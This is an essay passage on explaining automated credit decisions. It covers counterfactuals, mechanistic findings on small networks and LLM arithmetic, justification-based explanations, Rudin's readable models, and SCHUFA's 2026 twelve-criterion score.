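Günther and colleagues' positive results suggest a remedy: giving people facts about the model along with the explanation. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that an income of €35,000 would put them three points above the cutoff, and that the score never changes by more than one point per €1,000 of income. The applicant then knows that any income between €32,000 and €38,000 would bring approval if nothing else changed. Without the added facts, they would know only that €35,000 would.

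Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of information. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals giving a range of values significantly increased people's reliance on an AI compared with no explanation, but counterfactuals giving a single value did not. The effect appeared only when participants had full information about the inputs, and greater reliance is not always an improvement.

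The added fact also has to bear on the recipient's question. Of the 256 possible rules in the running example, 16 fit the sufficient reason and both counterfactuals. If the lender adds that a "yes" never counts against anyone, five remain, but they include both the original lender's rule and the rival's, so the applicant still doesn't know whether the record matters. If the original lender also adds that nobody gets a loan without a clean record, only its own rule remains.

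A few well-chosen facts can therefore repair much of the damage, but the applicant cannot check them from a single refusal, so someone with access to the model has to confirm them. Bordt and colleagues are right that such an examiner could test the model without reading any explanations, but the applicant would still need an explanation to know what to do next.

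## Whether learned systems have a logic to reconstruct

A lender can only disclose the logic of its model if the model has one. A sceptic could argue that large learned models do not:

- To reconstruct a system's logic is to find the rules that produce its behaviour.
- Training selects parameters because they perform well, and nothing makes them follow rules.
- No set of rules short enough to read reproduces a large model.
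- Logical reconstruction therefore does not suit large learned models.

If this is right, a lender that uses a deep network can still give applicants scores, similar cases or counterfactuals, but any rules it presents as the model's logic are made up.

### Fitting a rule and following one

The word "produce" makes the opening premise too strong. Kepler discovered true laws of planetary orbits, although nothing in a planet represents those laws. Similarly, the credit committee's rule correctly predicts every decision of the toy lender, although the program contains only weights and a threshold.

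Philosophers who wrote about "rational reconstruction" in the 1930s used the term in this weaker sense. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, how a scientist arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, where someone sets out the reasoning in the order a sound argument requires. A reconstruction belonged to the context of justification and did not have to match the scientist's actual thinking.

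The premise about training matters much less if a reconstruction only has to fit the behaviour, because a rule can be true of the outputs even if the parameters do not follow it. The premise still matters to anyone who wants to know the procedure that computes the outputs, or who has tested a rule on some inputs and wants to rely on it for others. With a large network, knowing that the rule corresponds to something inside would be a good reason to expect it to hold for untested inputs.

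### Rules and networks in the 1980s

Psychologists argued about whether learned systems have a logic to reconstruct after David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network in 1986 that had learned to form the past tense of English verbs. It correctly added "-ed" to many verbs it had not been trained on, although nobody had given it that rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that it also made errors unlike any child's, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

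Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that rules only approximate what networks do, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum physics. One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltage when a resistance increases. Its connections made answers that broke Ohm's law unlikely but did not forbid them. Given a consistent question and unlimited time, the network gave the answers physics requires. Given a contradictory question or too little time, it still settled on an answer that satisfied most of the constraints, whereas a program of strict rules would have produced no answer. The rules therefore described the network under ideal conditions, but Smolensky thought an exact account had to refer to its units.

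Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the approach in the same year. They observed that anyone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts are built from symbols, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. But a network could be trained to have one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that if a network's states have parts that it can recombine, the network is just one way of building a symbol system, and the rules for the symbols are the right explanation. If the states have no such parts, they argued, the network cannot explain how people think.

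They also pointed out that a symbol-processing machine can have its rules built into its wiring, with no written program anywhere. This counts against the sceptic, because failing to find a stored rule inside a system doesn't show that the system follows none.

Networks have since become better at recombining parts. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people did. Researchers can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had come to contain something like symbols, so they have to look inside the network.

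In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) recounts a bleaker possibility that David Marr raised in 1977. Some abilities may arise from many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description", in which case no shorter account would explain them. Researchers in the 1980s responded pragmatically by training a network first and looking for principles afterwards, for instance by damaging parts of it to see what changed.

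### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have since used this kind of search to find complete procedures in very small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. (On an ordinary clock, 8 + 7 = 3.) They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it began to answer the rest correctly.

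When the researchers took the finished network apart, they found a procedure based on trigonometry:

1. Turn each number a into a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. Combine the two points using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), which gives the point for the sum.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

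With k = 1, the numbers next to the correct answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer itself. The network used five different values of k, and adding the five waves makes the correct answer score clearly higher than the others. This formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

The claim that nothing makes parameters follow rules is false in this case, because the network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to. The likely cause is that training penalised large weights as well as wrong answers, and memorising thousands of unrelated pairs takes larger weights than one procedure that covers them all. Networks trained without a penalty of this kind kept memorising. Whether training leads to a general procedure can therefore depend on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

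However, networks can learn different procedures for the same task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks with slightly different designs on the same kind of addition. Some used the procedure above, which the researchers called the Clock. Others used one they called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction halfway between those numbers, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, so the network can treat opposite directions as the same answer. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, which has no direction, so a Pizza network needs several circles to cover every pair.

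Pizza and Clock networks can both give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so their answers alone would not tell them apart. Pizza networks, unlike Clock networks, are less confident about numbers that lie nearly opposite each other. The earlier finding was that many explanations can fit one network, but here an experiment shows which procedure each network uses.

In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both procedures are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Wilson Wu and colleagues had earlier studied networks that learned a related task, combining permutations. Two teams had already published different explanations of how such networks work, but Wu's team found both incomplete and proposed a third. Their explanation was exact enough to prove that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the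 time it takes to test every input.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and the results are less tidy. In a 2024 study, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined four models, including the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. About 1.5% of the units in each layer mattered for arithmetic. Most of these responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or an even number, and raised the scores of the answers that fit it.

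When a model computes 226 − 68, one unit might favour results between 150 and 180, another results that end in 8, and a third results between 140 and 165. No single unit can do the subtraction, but 158 is the only result that all three favour. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules of thumb have no fixed order, and they found that these heuristics accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

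Each of the heuristics is a rule that a person can read, even if a sceptic might welcome this result. The models lack a short rule that solves the whole task. Smolensky's account fits them well, since their many soft constraints together approximate the method taught in schools. On this account, a model should make mistakes where too few of its heuristics favour the right answer, and the schoolbook method would not predict where those mistakes occur.

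The matter is not settled, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock algorithm in two of the same models. The findings may be compatible, since a unit that responds to even results could be detecting a position on a circle. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths for the rough size and the last digit of a sum, which also seems to fall between a single algorithm and a collection of heuristics.

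### How long a rule can be

A simple count supports the premise that large models have no readable rules. Thirty yes/no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and a lender could approve or refuse each one, so there are 2 to the power of about a billion possible lenders. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, holds 24,000 bits. There are therefore at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ different pages, so almost none of the possible lenders has a rule that fits on one.

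But training does not pick a lender at random from all of these, and some of them follow a one-line rule, such as "Approve anyone with at least fifteen 'yes' answers." The count shows that few of the possible lenders have a short rule, but only experiments can show whether a particular trained model has one.

The sceptic is surely right that a whole language model has no short description. It has memorised capital cities, birthdays and spellings that follow from no general principle, so any rules that reproduced its answers would have to list each one. But one of its abilities could still have a short description, so the sceptic's conclusion holds for the model as a whole but not for everything it does.

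Simon and colleagues think the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight, activation and training example. They want a theory that gives up detail for insight and mainly describes coarse averages. Such a theory might explain why penalising large weights favours general procedures, but it would not explain to an applicant why a particular network refused their loan.

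A short rule's errors matter less when people know where they occur. Suppose a lender has two five-line summaries of its model, each correct for 95% of applicants. The first summary's errors are scattered unpredictably, while the second is wrong only for self-employed people. The lender can safely send the second summary to applicants who aren't self-employed and have staff examine the remaining cases individually.

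The lender can detect even some scattered errors. Before sending a letter, it can check that the summary agrees with the model about that applicant, and that changing the answers the summary cites changes the model's decision in the way the summary implies. A partial rule that passes these checks seems good enough for a letter about one refusal, but not for an auditor looking for discrimination, because it could be right about 98% of applicants and wrong about the 2% who were born abroad.

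### Explaining by reasons

People explain each other's choices without knowing how brains work. Zerilli argues that explanations of the same kind are often enough for learned models. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that one can predict a chess computer's moves by calculating the flow of electrons, by following the program line by line, or, far more easily, by treating the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. This last approach narrows twenty or thirty legal moves to perhaps four.

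Zerilli uses "beliefs" to mean a network's inputs and the generalisations it has learned, and "desires" to mean its task. He does not claim that a network literally has either. He describes a network that uses 80 facts about prisoners to predict who will reoffend. Suppose one of its generalisations is that prisoners are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores more than 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knows this can predict that the network will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low-risk, unless another of its generalisations makes that prisoner high-risk.

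An explanation like this must also track behaviour, which means that it lets people predict the system's outputs much better than by chance. Zerilli thinks that people can often judge a decision from such an explanation alone. His clearest example is a classifier that labelled a picture of a husky "wolf" because there was snow in the background. "It took snow as a sign of a wolf" contains nothing about weights or layers, yet it is all anyone needs to see that the reason was bad. (The researchers had deliberately chosen training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow.)

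Zerilli thinks critics who demand more hold machines to a double standard. When a council limits the height of buildings, it gives two or three reasons, and nobody asks what happened in the councillors' brains. A machine that takes over a human role should normally have to meet the same standard as the person it replaces, especially since human brains are no easier to interpret than neural networks.

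The comparison is a partial answer to people who demand a complete account of every weight, but it is a weaker defence of loose explanations. We accept people's stated reasons partly because we cannot rerun their decisions to check them, whereas a lender can rerun its model. A biased model also affects everyone who applies, while a biased loan officer affects only their own customers. It is therefore reasonable to expect more from an explanation of a model. Zerilli allows that such considerations can outweigh the presumption of equal treatment for people and models.

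Tracking behaviour better than chance is also too low a standard for explaining one decision. In the running example, the explanation "The model treats a clean record as a sign that someone will repay" easily meets that standard but wrongly predicts the decision on the refused applicant.

Zerilli cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as evidence that a few beliefs can be enough to predict a complicated system. Dressel and Farid studied COMPAS, a tool with 137 inputs that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They found that a model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Each was right about two times in three, so the two models could still disagree about many defendants.

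### Justification instead of workings

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) moves further from the workings of the model and argues that when a bank refuses credit, the law should require a justification. Górski relies on the distinction between discovery and justification. We expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing. A court that consults an expert can't simply say that the expert decided, and a bank that buys a score from an agency shouldn't be able to either.

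Górski's case against technical explanations is partly practical. Researchers showed lawyers texts in which a program had highlighted the words that mattered most to a classifier, and the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. He calls disclosures of this kind a "regulatory fiction" if they formally satisfy the law but give consumers nothing they can act on. He reports that Berlin's data-protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

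However, a good justification may not describe how the decision was made. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a clean record unless they live in one particular postcode, and it refuses an applicant who lives there. The lender writes that the applicant has a short stay and no steady income, that its lending policy treats both as risks, and that the law allows it to consider them. Every fact in the letter is true and the argument is sensible, but the model did not use income or length of stay. If the applicant finds a steady job and applies again from the same postcode, the model will still refuse them.

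The letter therefore fails Górski's own standard, because the applicant cannot act on it successfully. It also leaves out the postcode, which might be the basis for a discrimination complaint. EU law already partly guards against this, since the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

The risk grows when software writes the letters. Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of technical explanation methods. He concedes that the text could be convincing yet contain falsehoods, and proposes adding logical rules that express experts' knowledge of how the scoring system works. The rules would help only if they described the system accurately, so his proposal still faces the problem of faithfulness.

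Other people can hold judges to their reasons, a safeguard that the lender's letter lacks. An appeal court can overturn a decision if the reasons don't support it, and parties in later cases can rely on them. A lender could similarly promise to approve the applicant once the stated reasons no longer apply. It would then have a strong incentive to run the model with the relevant answers changed before sending the letter, and in the postcode case it would discover that the reasons were false.

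### Models whose rules people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and build readable ones instead. The model is then its own explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful to it. Her main example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

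Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful inputs, such as income or age. She argues that many models usually predict about equally well on such data, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible, but such a simple model isn't guaranteed to exist, and the evidence varies with the type of data.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up the separate effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. It scored 0.858 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. The graphs showed that the model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so sending them home would have been dangerous.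 Zerilli uses the same case to show that knowing a system's reasons may not be enough, since only someone with medical knowledge could see what was wrong with this model.

Broader comparisons mostly support Rudin for data in tables. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But when Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets in 2015, several ensembles predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the lending industry's standard readable method. A lender with millions of customers can make a lot of money from a small improvement. For photographs and ordinary language, no fully readable model comes close to the accuracy of a deep network.

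A model can have a readable form and still be too large for a person to understand as a whole. Zerilli distinguishes models that an expert can inspect piece by piece from those a person can take in all at once. An expert could inspect a sum with a thousand weights one weight at a time, but few borrowers would read all of it.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The German credit agency SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, has tried Rudin's approach on a very large scale. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA replaced its separate industry scores with a single score on 17 March 2026. The new score uses twelve pieces of data, down from about 250 (or around 100 by another count).

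SCHUFA awards points for each of the twelve criteria and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999. Expatica, a guide for foreigners living in Germany, lists some of the values. A person with no payment defaults gets 264 points, while someone who has settled a default can get as few as 100. The age of the oldest bank account is worth between 0 and 69 points, and the age of the oldest credit card between 0 and 81. Time at the current address also counts. SCHUFA promises in its FAQ that people can calculate the score themselves without statistical expertise.

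Because the points add up, the effect of one answer does not depend on the others, and anyone can read a counterfactual from the table. A person whose only bank account is more than twenty years old can see that replacing it with a new one might lower their score by up to 69 points. At least one case is not additive, since Huertas reports that SCHUFA calculates no score while a default remains unsettled.

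SCHUFA also now counts several credit inquiries within 28 days as one. It says that inquiries make up around 20% of the new score, compared with 40% of the earlier score for banks. It reports that 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If those shares apply to everyone on file, more than five million people moved down.

It is unclear how much less accurate the new score is than the old one. SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that client companies have confirmed this in tests, but Huertas gives no figures. Huertas suggests that lenders check whether they need additional data or models of their own.

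The published formula did not satisfy everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes complaints from March to May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in savings and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others could not find out why their rating had fallen. The federation picked out striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are. But they do show that even a readable rule leaves some things unexplained. The new score's formula cannot explain a fall from the old score, because the old formula was never public in the same way.

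Other complaints were about justification. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one person whose score depended partly on how long they had lived there. That person could learn from a table of points how many they would lose by moving, but not why they should lose any. SCHUFA could try to answer with figures on how often recent movers default, though some people would still think the deduction unfair. A 22-year-old, who could not have had a credit card for fifteen years, complained of losing out because of his age.

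Companies do not have to use the new score. About a quarter of those that used the industry scores had switched by March 2026, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found further SCHUFA models alongside the readable one, including some that are more complex and a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA has rejected the charge that it is less open than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). But someone refused a mortgage can add up the new score's twelve numbers correctly and still not know the logic of the refusal, because the bank may have used a different score.
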